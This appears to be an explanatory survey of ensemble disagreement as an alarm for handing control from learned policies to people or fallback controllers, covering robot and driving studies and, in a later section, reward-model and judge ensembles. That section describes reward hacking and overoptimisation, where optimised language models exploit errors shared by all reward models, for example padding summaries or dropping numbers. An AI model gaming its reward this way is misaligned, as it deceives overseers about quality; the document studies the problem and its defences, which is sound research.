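At each step, every member of the ensemble proposes an action or estimates an action's value. The system calculates the variance of these outputs and hands over control if it exceeds a threshold. Suppose five networks steer a car. On a familiar bend, they propose angles of 4, 5, 5, 5 and 6 degrees. On a snow-covered bend, they propose −10, −5, 5, 15 and 20 degrees. The average is 5 degrees both times, but the variance is 0.4 on the first bend and 130 on the second. With a threshold of 10, the car steers itself round the first bend and hands over to the driver on the second.

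A lower threshold catches more dangers but interrupts more often. Take an agent that makes 1,000 decisions, 20 of them dangerous.

| Threshold | Dangers caught | Dangers missed | Needless interruptions | Share of alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 18 | 2 | 196 | 8% |
| Medium | 14 | 6 | 49 | 22% |
| High | 8 | 12 | 10 | 44% |

The medium threshold is best if a missed danger is as bad as 10 needless interruptions, and the low threshold is best if it is as bad as 100. Most alarms are false even at the high threshold, because dangers are rare.

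Designers usually set the threshold from recorded data. They can limit interruptions by choosing a value that few readings from successful runs exceed, or limit missed dangers. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) takes the second approach for power grids. It collects critical states, where the learned policy does worse than a trusted reference policy, and the designer chooses what share of them the alarm may miss. With 200 critical states and a tolerance of 5%, the threshold is set just above the ten lowest uncertainty scores. This limits misses only among the recorded states and does not limit false alarms. Conformal methods, such as Huriot and colleagues' moving threshold, can add a formal limit on errors. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) proposes replacing the threshold with a learned rule for when to alert the operator.

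### EnsembleDAgger

Much of this work builds on *EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018), which extends DAgger (dataset aggregation). In DAgger, a novice policy learns from an expert while the two share control. The expert labels every state they visit with the action it would take, and the novice retrains on all the labels after each run. When the novice acts, it reaches states that the expert would never visit, and the expert's labels there teach it how to recover, but the novice can also cause an accident. Plain DAgger chooses who acts at random, with weighted odds.

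EnsembleDAgger replaces the coin toss with two tests. The novice is an ensemble, and it acts only if

‖ā − a_expert‖² ≤ τ and σ² ≤ χ,

where ā is the average of the members' proposed actions, a_expert is the expert's action, σ² is the variance of the proposals, and τ and χ are thresholds. Otherwise the expert acts.

The first test, taken from an earlier method, is not enough by itself because any single τ is too strict in some places and too loose in others. A small steering error is harmless in an open field but dangerous beside a wall. Menda and colleagues reason that experts tend to keep away from danger, so a state unlike those in the records is more likely to be close to failure. They therefore use the variance, which should be high in unfamiliar states, as a substitute for the unknown distance to danger. They acknowledge that this fails at bottlenecks, where the expert often has to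 pass close to danger. For example, if a robot learns from an expert who regularly drives through a narrow gate, the variance there should be low even though the gate is risky.

The first experiment used a simulated pendulum that had to balance upright, with ten networks as the novice. For a fair comparison, the thresholds of the variance and distance tests were set so that each test let the novice act in the same share of all states. The variance test let it act near states that the expert had labelled. The distance test let it act in scattered states, some of them dangerous, where its action matched the expert's by chance.

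They then fixed the thresholds in advance and repeated six rounds of training 30 times. With the variance test alone, the pendulum never left the region from which the expert could recover, and the novice learned faster. With the distance test alone, the pendulum sometimes left that region at both thresholds they tried, and the stricter threshold reduced these failures but slowed learning. The variance test's record of no failures in 180 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2%.

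The second task was HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with five networks. Menda and colleagues measured the novice's score alone and the pair's score during training. For the same loss in the pair's score, the variance test produced a better novice than the distance test. Using both tests protected the pair's score best. But the task has no definition of failure, so the result shows only that the variance test protected the score.

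The distance test needs the expert's action for comparison, so it works only during training or close supervision. A system can keep using the variance test after the expert has left, because that test doesn't need the expert's action.

### Sharing control instead of switching

Switching control to a person can itself cause an accident if the robot is moving fast. The person takes time to react, and the command may jump from the novice's action to a very different one. *CubeDAgger* (Kobayashi, 2026) makes three changes to EnsembleDAgger to prevent this.

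The first change makes the variance threshold easier to set, which is hard in ordinary training because nobody knows in advance how widely the members will differ. CubeDAgger adds a constraint that keeps the member furthest from the expert's action within the threshold, but also stops all the members from matching the expert exactly. The second change replaces switching with a weighted compromise between the expert's action and the members' proposals. The expert's weight depends on how well its action fits the spread of the proposals, and each member's weight depends on its confidence. The third change adds random exploration that changes gradually between steps, so that a person can correct for it.

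Kobayashi compared the methods on three simulated robots, with 21 random seeds each. EnsembleDAgger with a loose distance threshold caused large drops in score during training. With a tight threshold, the score stayed high, but the trained policy performed poorly under random disturbances. CubeDAgger's policies performed better under disturbances than those from either version of EnsembleDAgger, and its score fell less during training than EnsembleDAgger's did with the loose threshold.

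In a physical test, a four-legged robot had to scoop up three balls with a net attached to its body while a person guided it through a camera. With EnsembleDAgger, the novice policy kept control early in the episodes. The operator made exaggerated movements to regain control, and the sudden switches caused collisions with walls. Kobayashi ran EnsembleDAgger only once because of the burden on the operator. CubeDAgger completed three 30-minute trials, and by the end of each the policy had scooped up all three balls. In 15 further tests, the trained policies scooped up all three balls eight times. A single trial of EnsembleDAgger is weak evidence, although it failed in the way Kobayashi had predicted.

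The compromise gives up one of the main attractions of an alarm, that the person can do something else until it sounds, because CubeDAgger needs the expert to supply an action at every step. The blended action may also be worse than either of the actions it combines, as with AutoSafe.

### Two alarms at a road junction

Disagreement between the networks does not measure aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance. If a parked lorry hides a side road, driving on is risky even when all the networks agree on how risky it is. In *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021) therefore gave an agent separate warnings for aleatoric uncertainty and for uncertainty caused by missing knowledge.

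Each of their ten networks predicts the whole range of possible returns instead of only the average. It does this through quantiles. The 10% quantile, for example, is the value that the return falls below one time in ten. With Z_k,q as network k's estimate of quantile q for an action, the two measures are

aleatoric uncertainty = variance over q of (average of Z_k,q over k),

epistemic uncertainty = variance over k of (average of Z_k,q over q).

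Suppose there are only two networks and two equally likely outcomes. If both networks predict −10 with bad luck and 10 with good luck, the aleatoric variance is 100 and the epistemic variance is zero. If one network always predicts 10 and the other always predicts −10, the aleatoric variance is zero and the epistemic variance is 100. Each network has a fixed random function added to its output.

The vehicle follows the agent's choice if the aleatoric variance is below σ_a² and the epistemic variance is below σ_e². Otherwise, a fallback policy stops the vehicle before the junction if there is still room to brake. If there is not, the vehicle follows the agent's choice anyway.

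Hoel and colleagues tested this with a simulated 12-metre truck that had to cross a busy road with its view partly blocked. They trained each agent five times and ran it through 1,000 test episodes. The cars never braked for the truck, which made collisions more common than they would be on a real road.

| Agent | Collisions | Average crossing time |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deep Q-learning | 4.0% | 31.7 s |
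| Ensemble, no limits | 0.9% | 32.0 s |
| Ensemble, σ_a = 3.0 | 0.6% | 33.8 s |
| Ensemble, σ_a = 2.0 | 0.5% | 38.4 s |
| Ensemble, σ_a = 1.5 | 0.3% | 47.2 s |
| Ensemble, σ_a = 1.0 | 0.0% | 71.1 s |
| Ensemble, σ_a = 1.5 and σ_e = 1.0 | 0.0% | 48.9 s |

The last two rows show why it helps to limit both chance and disagreement. With only the limit on chance, set at σ_a = 1.5, some collisions remained. Tightening that limit removed them but added 24 seconds to the crossing, while also limiting disagreement removed them and added less than 2 seconds. Hoel and colleagues think that some of the collisions happened in situations that were rare in training, where the networks still disagreed. An operator can also adjust both limits after training, whereas an agent trained to be averse to risk needs retraining for each level of caution.

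In the unfamiliar situations, the crossing cars had top speeds of up to 25 metres per second, compared with a maximum of 15 in training. Collisions rose sharply when there was no limit on disagreement. A strict limit kept them close to zero, but the truck more often waited until time ran out. If the ensemble was too small or the random functions too weak, the networks did not disagree enough to reveal the fast cars. Ensemble size had little effect in ordinary traffic, so a designer who tested only there could choose an ensemble too small to detect unfamiliar situations.

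Training the method took 96 hours on a desktop computer, compared with 12 for standard deep Q-learning, although Hoel and colleagues had not tried to make it fast. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a later method that attaches several output heads to one shared network. It also estimates both kinds of uncertainty, and uses the estimates to regulate expert advice during training.

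### Switching controllers in a chemistry laboratory

Jones, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-CHEM*, used disagreement to protect a robot arm that handles vials and beakers. They trained 15 networks to imitate demonstrations, each on a random quarter of the data. The arm follows the average of the networks' proposals until their disagreement triggers an alarm. A slower controller with hand-written rules then finishes the task.

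The system tracks seven variances, one for each component of an action. For each variance, Jones and colleagues collected the readings from successful runs and set the threshold at the level that 90%, 95% or 99% of them fell below. At the 90% level, one reading in ten exceeds the threshold even in successful runs. If a single high reading triggered a switch, this would cause five false alarms a second for each component at 50 decisions a second. The system therefore switches only when more than two components have each exceeded their thresholds at least eight times in the last nine or ten steps. The researchers tried counts from one to ten, and eight gave the best balance between catching failures and avoiding false alarms.

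They tested the arm in simulation on lifting an object, moving it to another place, and inserting a vial into a rack. The table gives success rates over 300 episodes, first without switching and then with switching at the 90% level.

| Members | Lifting | Moving | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.7% / – | 67.7% / – | 21.3% / – |
| 5 | 83.3% / 96.0% | 63.7% / 94.3% | 51.7% / 60.0% |
| 10 | 93.0% / 96.3% | 69.0% / 96.3% | 55.0% / 67.3% |
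| 15 | 92.0% / 98.0% | 83.0% / 96.7% | 42.0% / 68.0% |

Switching raised the success rate in every case. Without it, the success rate for insertion fell from 55% with ten members to 42% with 15. Jones and colleagues suggest that averaging more proposals produced smaller movements, so the arm ran out of time. Some of the fall may be due to chance, because the ten-member result varied by about 10 percentage points between batches of 100 episodes. With switching, 15 members did about as well as ten. A large ensemble may therefore still be useful for deciding when to switch, even when its average is a poor guide to action. A designer could let one network or a small group choose the action and use the rest only to measure disagreement.

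The effect on safety was less consistent. Jones and colleagues counted an incident whenever the arm dropped an object or tilted it by more than 45 degrees. When moving objects, a single network caused incidents in 11.3% of episodes, while ensembles with switching at the 95% level caused them in 1.7% to 3.0%. On insertion, the rate was 62.3% for the single network and 33.0%, 24.7% and 22.7% for ensembles of 5, 10 and 15 networks with switching at the 90% level. But most of the improvement on insertion came from using an ensemble, and switching did not reduce incidents there as it did on the other tasks. During lifting, the rule-based controller sometimes took over at a bad moment and tipped the object over.

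Some failures did not trigger a handover because the networks' disagreement stayed below the threshold while they left a vial slightly out of place in the rack. In other cases the vial had already toppled, and no controller could put it back. The experiments did not test the rule-based controller alone, so they do not show how much of the success with switching came from good timing and how much from handing over to a more reliable controller. The team also demonstrated the system on a physical arm but reported no success rates.

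### Handing control back

A system that hands over control also needs a rule for taking it back. *AutoIntervene* (2026) shows how this can go wrong when a robot and a human operator take turns. One earlier method used the same threshold for handing over and resuming, so a slight rise in the score after the robot resumed could return control to the operator at once. Another compared the robot's proposed actions with the operator's, which differ widely while the operator is fixing a mistake, so the operator stayed in control. In *AutoIntervene*, the robot hands over when its camera images are unfamiliar, and resumes only when the images are familiar again and its proposed actions resemble those in successful runs. Phan and colleagues' rover similarly avoided rapid switching by requiring more distance from obstacles to resume than to continue.

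*VLA Handover* (2026) studies robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which are networks that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. A small model on the robot hands over to a larger one on a server when two scores both exceed their thresholds, and the larger model keeps control until the episode ends. The system requires both scores because either can rise when nothing is wrong. Lowering the thresholds gives the larger model more time to prevent a failure, but it also increases requests to the server, and a needless handover can spoil a task that the small model would have completed.

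At the other extreme, *RESETTLE* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) hands over for a single action, and it also needs no ensemble. It draws two proposals from the same policy, which generates actions partly at random, and measures how far apart they are. If the difference exceeds the 95th percentile of its values on the training data twice in a row, the robot makes one corrective movement towards the most similar moment in a successful demonstration, and then the original policy resumes. Over 10,030 simulated cases, this raised the success rates of three policies from 49.3% to 58.0%, from 70.0% to 73.7% and from 80.2% to 84.6%. The gains were largest when the robot started in an unusual position, where the best policy's success rate rose from 61.0% to 82.4%. That policy did not improve when only the lighting changed.

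Two proposals from one policy can also differ when there is no danger, because the demonstrators did the task in several good ways. Chen and colleagues accept that the signal shows whether the choice of action is unstable, not whether the action is right. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) studies another possible substitute for the ensemble. It uses a single policy's internal features to estimate how well the training data cover a situation, and examines whether this estimate is as useful as an ensemble for deciding when to call a stronger supervisor.

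### Disagreement as a training reward

Before deployment, a designer can also use disagreement to train the agent to stay in states where the ensemble members agree. This helps with the main weakness of behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to copy recorded actions. A small mistake takes the policy to a state that the expert never visited, where it makes larger mistakes. In the worst case, the policy's total shortfall relative to the expert grows with the square of the episode's length.

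Brantley, Sun and Henaff (2020), in *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning* (DRIL), trained an ensemble on the expert's records and used the variance of its predictions as a penalty. DRIL alternates between copying the expert's recorded actions and reinforcement learning in the environment, with a reward of 1 when the variance is below a threshold and −1 when it is above. The threshold is a high percentile of the variance on the expert's data. The policy learns to return to familiar states without further input from the expert.

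Brantley and colleagues proved that, if training finds a nearly optimal policy, the policy's shortfall relative to the expert grows in proportion to cT, where T is the episode's length and c is a coefficient that depends on the problem. In a small example on which cloning does badly, c is at most 12. For an episode of 500 steps, cT is then at most 6,000, while T² is 250,000, leaving aside constant factors. But c is small only if the ensemble's members disagree clearly wherever the policy might stray from the expert's data. If they agree completely in a state the policy can reach but the expert never visits, the theorem provides no guarantee.

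Training the policy also requires the copying updates. Suppose an expert takes a wrong turn 10% of the time. With enough data, all the ensemble members learn this rate, so they agree about both the right turn and the wrong one. A policy trained on agreement alone could take the wrong turn every time without penalty.

In the original experiments, DRIL outperformed cloning on most of six Atari games and roughly matched it on most of six control tasks. *Continuous Mean-Zero Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning (CMZ-DRIL)* (Ford, Gardner and colleagues, 2024) replaced the two-valued reward with one that varies continuously around zero. With a handful of demonstrations, the resulting agents resembled the expert more closely on several measures than agents trained with earlier methods.

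In *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies*, Petrazzini and Antonelo (2026) found a serious problem when they trained agents to drive a simulated racing car from images, using an ensemble of five. One of the two experts produced many commands outside the permitted range, which the program clipped, and the other stayed within the range. The table gives average scores over 100 episodes for the best cloned policy, the best policy saved during DRIL training, and the same agent at the end of training. A score above 900 counts as solving the task.

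| Demonstrations | Cloning | DRIL at its best | DRIL at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, clipped expert | 216 | 348 | 143 |
| 20, clipped expert | 758 | 802 | 218 |
| 1, bounded expert | 161 | 341 | 184 |
| 20, bounded expert | 794 | 738 | 267 |

DRIL's best policies beat cloning by 61% and 112% with one demonstration, but with 20, one was 6% better and the other 7% worse. Each result comes from one training run, so the small differences mean little. The collapse by the end of training is much larger and happened in every case, and larger ensembles and wider networks did not prevent it. Petrazzini and Antonelo found the best policies by checking the true driving score, which may not be available to a designer who needs DRIL because they have no reward.

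One cause was probably that the reward carried too little information. It stayed at 1 for most steps for agents whose actions were always within the permitted range, even when the car drove badly or left the track, because the measured disagreement rarely crossed the threshold. The measure may have contributed, because it multiplies the variance by the square of the action's size. An agent that halves its steering and throttle therefore cuts its measured disagreement to a quarter without reaching more familiar states.

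## Whether disagreement marks danger

Handing over control when an ensemble disagrees works only if its members disagree more in dangerous states than in safe ones. EnsembleDAgger and the truck at the road junction relied on this assumption. An example with five networks steering a car shows two ways it can fail.

| | Members agree | Members disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Following the policy is safe | On a straight, empty road, all five steer straight ahead. No alarm sounds, and the car needs none. | With two clear lanes ahead, three networks choose the left lane and two the right. The alarm is needless. |
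| Following the policy is dangerous | On black ice that looks like a wet road, all five keep up their speed. No alarm sounds. | On a snow-covered bend, the five steer at very different angles. The alarm is useful. |

Changing the alarm's threshold does not help on the black ice, where the variance is as low as on the empty road.

Researchers often measure how well an alarm separates danger from safety by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous state has a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. Suppose the disagreement is 9, 6 and 2 in three dangerous states, and 1, 3, 4 and 5 in four safe ones. The dangerous state has the higher score in 9 of the 12 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than chance, and anything below 0.5 means disagreement tends to be higher where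 the agent is safe. When the outcome is the size of an error rather than a yes or no, researchers use the rank correlation ρ. It is 1 if ranking the cases by disagreement and by error gives the same order, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

### How shared errors defeat an ensemble

Suppose each of five ensemble members errs in 10% of states. If their errors are independent, all five err together in 0.1⁵ of states, or 0.001%. If instead 8 of those 10 percentage points come from a blind spot that all the members share, they err together in at least 8% of states, which is 8,000 times as often. If they also make the same mistake in those states, an alarm triggered by any disagreement will miss at least four-fifths of each member's errors. Adding five more members with the same blind spot would leave the 8% unchanged, even though ten members with independent errors would all err together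 in only one state in ten billion.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, worked out the same problem for errors of varying size. Their ensembles consist of judges, which are models that score a language model's answers. Let J be the number of judges, σ² the variance of each judge's error, and c the average correlation between two judges' errors. If the judges are equally accurate and none is consistently more generous than the others,

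variance of the average score's error = σ²(1/J + c(J − 1)/J),

expected disagreement = σ²(1 − c)(J − 1)/J.

If five judges each have an error variance σ² of 1 and their errors are independent, their average has an error variance of 0.2 and their disagreement is 0.8. If the correlation c between their errors is 0.8, the error variance of the average rises to 0.84 and the disagreement falls to 0.16. Shared error therefore makes the ensemble less accurate while making it look more certain.

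Afrin and Shihab also proved that no calculation on the judges' scores can reveal an error that all of them share. Five judges might each give an answer 8 out of 10 because it deserves an 8, or because it deserves a 5 and they all overrate it by 3 points. The scores are the same either way, so only evidence from outside the ensemble can distinguish the two cases.

Real models share many errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine language models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. If the models had erred independently, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one item, but they were all wrong on 51. Kohli calculates that the nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent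 ones, and that no number of similar models could exceed about 2.6.

Disagreement still helped predict errors in this test. The nine models were unanimous on 319 items, and 29 of those verdicts (9%) were wrong. About 37% of the majority verdicts on the other 681 items were wrong. Flagging every split vote would have caught about 90% of the wrong verdicts, but it would have flagged two-thirds of all items. The reference answers are also somewhat uncertain, because people often disagree about such sentences.

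A designer cannot estimate how often all members will fail together from how often pairs do. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves this for three or more models. For example, three members might each err in half of states, with any two erring together in a quarter, as independent members would. These rates hold if all three err together in a quarter of states and each errs alone in a different quarter. They also hold if each pair errs without the third in a different quarter of states and no member errs in the rest. All three fail together in 25% of states in the first case and in none in the second.

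Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers, including the leading models of mid-2026, on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 problems, or 5.2%, while a standard statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3%. The count is small, and an error in the answer key would look the same as an error shared by all the models. The models may also have given different wrong answers, in which case their disagreement would have been a warning.

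### An early test with lava

In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) tested ensembles both for choosing actions and for raising an alarm. They trained agents on a limited number of maps, then ran them on new ones, counting any step into lava as a catastrophe.

The first maps were 5 × 5 grids with one lava cell and one goal. Even after training on 1,000 maps, deep Q-learning agents sometimes walked into the lava on new ones. Averaging the Q-values of nine separately trained agents significantly reduced these catastrophes, as did a classifier that blocked actions it predicted to be fatal. In one state, one of the nine agents would have stepped into the lava, but the averaged Q-values favored another action.

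The second environment was a simplified version of CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent runs and jumps towards a coin. Kenton and colleagues trained five agents with PPO on 10, 25, 50 or 200 levels. Neither a majority vote nor an average of their policies significantly reduced catastrophes on new levels. The researchers suspect that timing explains the difference from the grid environment. In the grid, the fatal action comes one step before the catastrophe, whereas in CoinRun the agent jumps and lands in the lava several steps later.

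They then used the ensemble only to predict catastrophes. The alarm score was

U = αμ + βσ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the five agents' value estimates, and α and β are weights. On 1,000 new levels, including σ improved predictions one step ahead for agents trained on 10 levels. It helped less for predictions ten steps ahead and for agents trained on more levels.

This is weaker support for an alarm than it first appears. Kenton and colleagues point out that an agent in mid-air cannot avoid the lava, so a warning one step before the landing comes too late. A useful alarm would have to sound before the jump, when disagreement was less informative.

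### A robot arm whose policies made the same mistake

*TAIL-Safe* (Ahmed and Begum, 2026) tested disagreement as an alarm for a robot arm picking a particular sweet out of a cluttered workspace. Ahmed and Begum trained five imitation policies with different random starts and data orders, and measured disagreement as the variance of their proposed actions. Over 480 episodes with 59,779 steps, the alarm did little better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.525. When a policy failed, the others tended to propose the same wrong action. Averaging the five actions did not help either, and lowered the safety score of the flagged steps.

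The paper's own method, TAIL-Safe, learns a safety score from three measures: whether the camera can see the object, whether the scene resembles the training data, and whether the gripper is well placed. The score estimates the worst value these measures will reach later in the episode. Its AUROC was 0.999, compared with 0.987 for a more ordinary classifier trained on the same steps.

The comparison favours the learned scores in two ways. First, they were trained on examples of failure, which Ahmed and Begum generated by disturbing the robot in a simulated copy of the workspace, while the ensemble saw only successful demonstrations. Second, the labels may have been close to what the method itself measures. The paper does not explain how each step was labelled safe or unsafe, and a combination of the three measures at the current moment, without predicting the future, also scored 0.999. Both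 problems make 0.999 hard to interpret, but 0.525 is still a poor result.

Jones and colleagues raised a laboratory arm's success rates by switching controllers when its networks disagreed, which seems to contradict this finding. But some of that gain may have come from the controller that took over, and the arm's networks were more likely to differ because each learned from its own sample of the data.

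### When the world changes but still looks familiar

In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) tested disagreement in a world model, a network that predicts the result of a robot's action so that a planner can compare actions before trying one. Their simulated robot pushes a T-shaped block around a table. Three predictors, trained on resampled data, work with features that a fixed image network extracts from camera frames. Another network converts those features into the block's position, so the researchers could compare disagreement with physical error in pixels.

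Under familiar conditions, disagreement between the predictors was a useful sign of error one step ahead. Across 9,400 predictions, it correlated with physical error at ρ = 0.56 and identified the worst quarter of errors at each step with an AUROC of 0.80. When the predictors built on their own earlier predictions, as they do when a planner compares long sequences of actions, ρ fell to 0.22 and AUROC to 0.62 by the fifteenth step.

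Khan and Šiljak then changed the simulated world partway through each of 200 runs and compared each with an otherwise identical run without the change. The predictors always received the latest real frames and predicted only one step ahead.

| Change | Physical error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Floor becomes slippery | × 2.79 | × 0.77 |
| Friction between pusher and block rises | × 1.45 | × 1.07 |
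| Something shoves the block | × 11.2 | × 1.00 |
| Lighting changes | unchanged | × 1.13 |

On the slippery floor, the predictors' error more than doubled while their disagreement fell. An alarm set to sound in 5% of normal runs sounded in only 2% of the slippery ones. Disagreement rose most when the lighting changed, which had no effect on the block. The predictors had no information about the shove when it happened, but two steps later, when the displaced block was in full view, disagreement was still down by about a quarter.

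The camera frames did contain evidence of the slippery floor, since a small classifier could detect it from the same features with an AUROC of 0.77. To test whether the predictors used this evidence, Khan and Šiljak replaced the earlier frames with copies of the current one, which removed all signs of movement. Prediction error changed by less than 3%, even on the slippery floor. The predictors had learned not to use the block's motion, probably because the training data contained only one level of friction and the block normally stopped as soon as the pusher did. Because all three ignored this evidence, it could not make their predictions disagree.

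Disagreement can rise when inputs are unfamiliar, as it did when Hoel and colleagues' truck met unusually fast cars, but it is unlikely to rise when familiar inputs have unfamiliar consequences, such as when a floor becomes slippery without looking different. Many real dangers are of the second kind, including worn brakes and a heavier load inside the same box.

The study covers one simulated task, and its three predictors were trained for about 5% as many steps as the published model they copied. More training would change the amount of disagreement and might change how often the alarm sounds. But Khan and Šiljak found that the published model also failed to account for the block's movement, so undertraining does not explain this failure.

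Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, found that disagreement also became a poor guide to prediction error on unfamiliar data. The study used five predictors for a simulated two-legged runner, again with a shared, fixed image network. The correlation between disagreement and prediction error was ρ = 0.678 when the situations came from a policy trained to do the task, but 0.027 (95% interval −0.029 to 0.080) with random actions. A further experiment varied the starting situation and the later actions separately, and the correlation weakened as either became less familiar.

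Here error means error in the image features, which may differ from physical error. In Khan and Šiljak's tests, disagreement tracked feature errors much better than errors in the block's position. A designer who checks only the features could therefore conclude that an alarm works when it is a poor guide to where the block will end up.

Another possible cause of false confidence is that a model's imagined runs drift back towards familiar states. According to Khan and Šiljak, Berger and colleagues (2026) observed this in a different kind of world model, where disagreement shrank during the drift even as the predictions grew less accurate. Khan and Šiljak did not see this pattern. In their long runs, disagreement kept rising, but it no longer showed which predictions were worst.

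### Reward-model ensembles and the search for shared errors

Shared errors have more opportunity to do harm in language-model training. Developers commonly train a reward model on people's preferences between answers, then use reinforcement learning to make the language model's answers score highly. If the reward model overrates some kind of answer, the language model learns to produce more answers of that kind. Beyond some point, the score keeps rising while the real quality falls, which researchers call overoptimisation.

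An ensemble should help, because an answer that one reward model scores too highly may not get inflated scores from the others. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models and compared three ways of combining their scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus λ times the variance. A much larger reward model stood in for human judgement and labelled the training data. In one condition, the researchers reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate human inconsistency.

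When the program picked the best of up to 12,500 answers, neither the lowest score nor the variance penalty led to overoptimisation, but the plain average did when a quarter of the labels were wrong. With reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation, and eliminated it only when Coste and colleagues added a small penalty for moving away from the original language model. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimisation required a penalty 20 times as large, which lowered performance.

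Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion using data from human raters. The five models in Coste and colleagues' ensembles all started from the same pretrained language model. Eisenstein and colleagues instead pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds and turned each into five reward models. The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on familiar data, but they differed more on the answers that optimisation produced, especially when they came from different pretraining runs.

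Ensembles drawn from different pretraining runs worked better than ensembles from a single run. On a summarising task, a reward model or an ensemble picked the best of several summaries, and a larger reward model compared that summary with one from the original model. The picked summary won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble from one pretraining run and 90% with an ensemble from five runs.

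But even the most varied ensembles failed to prevent some faults. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half of the answers were formatted as lists, compared with 8% in the training data. Summaries from models trained for quality doubled in length and copied more of the source text. Summaries from models trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, which left fewer facts to get wrong. Every reward model in the ensembles rewarded these changes. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that optimisation moves answers far from the training data, where all the reward models extrapolate wrongly in the same way.

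A robot meets a shared blind spot by accident, whereas an optimised language model is pushed towards one. Afrin and Shihab put a limit on the effect when a program picks the best-scoring of K answers. If errors follow something like a bell curve and v is the variance of the average score's error, the chosen answer's score exceeds its true quality by an expected amount of at most

√(2v log K),

apart from any constant generosity in the scores. With five judges, σ² at 1 and 32 answers, the limit is 1.2 if the judges' errors are independent and 2.4 if their correlation is 0.8. It also rises with the number of answers searched.

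More cautious ways of combining the scores do not solve this. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, showed that the average, the lowest score and the variance penalty are all limits or approximations of one formula:

adjusted reward = −β log E[e^(−r/β)],

where r is a member's score, E averages over the members, and β sets the degree of pessimism. A very large β gives the average, and a β close to zero gives the lowest score. In between, the result is roughly the average minus the variance divided by 2β. If two members give scores of 1 and 3, the formula gives nearly 2 for a large β, about 1.6 when β is 1, and nearly 1 when β is tiny. If both give 3, it gives 3 for every β. Pessimism of this kind lowers a score only where the members differ.

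*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the errors of an ensemble's members are unbiased, training against a larger ensemble approaches the best possible result, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n members. Mistakes that the members share do not average out, so the members converge on the same flawed preferences.

Afrin and Shihab tested five judges on school mathematics problems with known answers. For each of 120 problems, the judges chose among 32 attempts by a small language model. Choosing by the average of the five scores gave a correct answer for 10% of the problems, compared with 7.5% for the best single judge and about 37% for a perfect selector. Taking the lowest score, penalising disagreement or weighting the judges by their error correlations gave 10.8%, an improvement too small to distinguish from chance. The full ensemble chose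 a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a typical single judge and overrated its choices less.

The most favourable recent result comes from outside language models. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, reduced the reward where an ensemble's value estimates disagreed or where human raters gave inconsistent labels. This cut incidents of reward hacking by up to 93.6% in simple decision tasks and simulated robot control. Because the method combined both signals, the result does not show how much ensemble disagreement contributed. Ensembles are nevertheless the most common way to measure a reward model's uncertainty, according to *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing such measures.

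### More varied members, familiarity and outside checks

Making the members more varied can help, as Eisenstein and colleagues' pretraining experiment shows, but the benefits seem limited for language models. Chen compared 15 models from nine developers on a mixed set of questions, and the average error correlation was 0.53 between models from the same developer and 0.46 between models from different ones. On a harder set, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. Changing developer therefore removes only a small part of the shared error. In consensus sampling, greater variety also leads to more abstention, because the safe models overlap less.

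Using differently built predictors cannot help if they all lack the same evidence or have all learned to ignore it. Khan and Šiljak expect that ten such predictors would miss the slippery floor if none of them used the block's movement. They suggest predictors that infer the current friction or load from how objects have just responded, but they have not yet tested whether disagreement would then give a useful warning. Training with several levels of friction would probably fix this failure, but another robot might face a change in something else that never varied in its training data.

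A separate measure of familiarity could catch cases where the members agree far from their training data. Vakalis gave equal weight to disagreement and a familiarity score based on how far a situation's features lay from the training data. This rule improved the rank correlation with error by 0.024 in the group of models it was designed for. Vakalis then applied the rule unchanged to two other kinds of world model.

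| World model | Disagreement alone | Disagreement and familiarity | Familiarity alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | 0.776 | 0.756 | 0.521 |
| LeWorldModel | 0.417 | 0.388 | 0.140 |

Adding familiarity to disagreement made the ranking slightly worse in both tests. Both tests used the same task, and another way of combining the two measures might do better. But on a slippery floor, a familiarity score based on images has the same weakness as disagreement, because the floor looks normal.

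A robot can address the problem more directly with an outside check, such as comparing each prediction with what happens next. In Khan and Šiljak's tests, the prediction error doubled on the slippery floor and rose fivefold after the shove. An alarm based on prediction error sounded in 85% of the runs with a shove, while one based on disagreement sounded in 6%. Like Huriot and colleagues' moving threshold, the prediction-error alarm reacts only after a prediction has failed, so it suits danger that builds gradually better than sudden danger, such as a step off a ledge.

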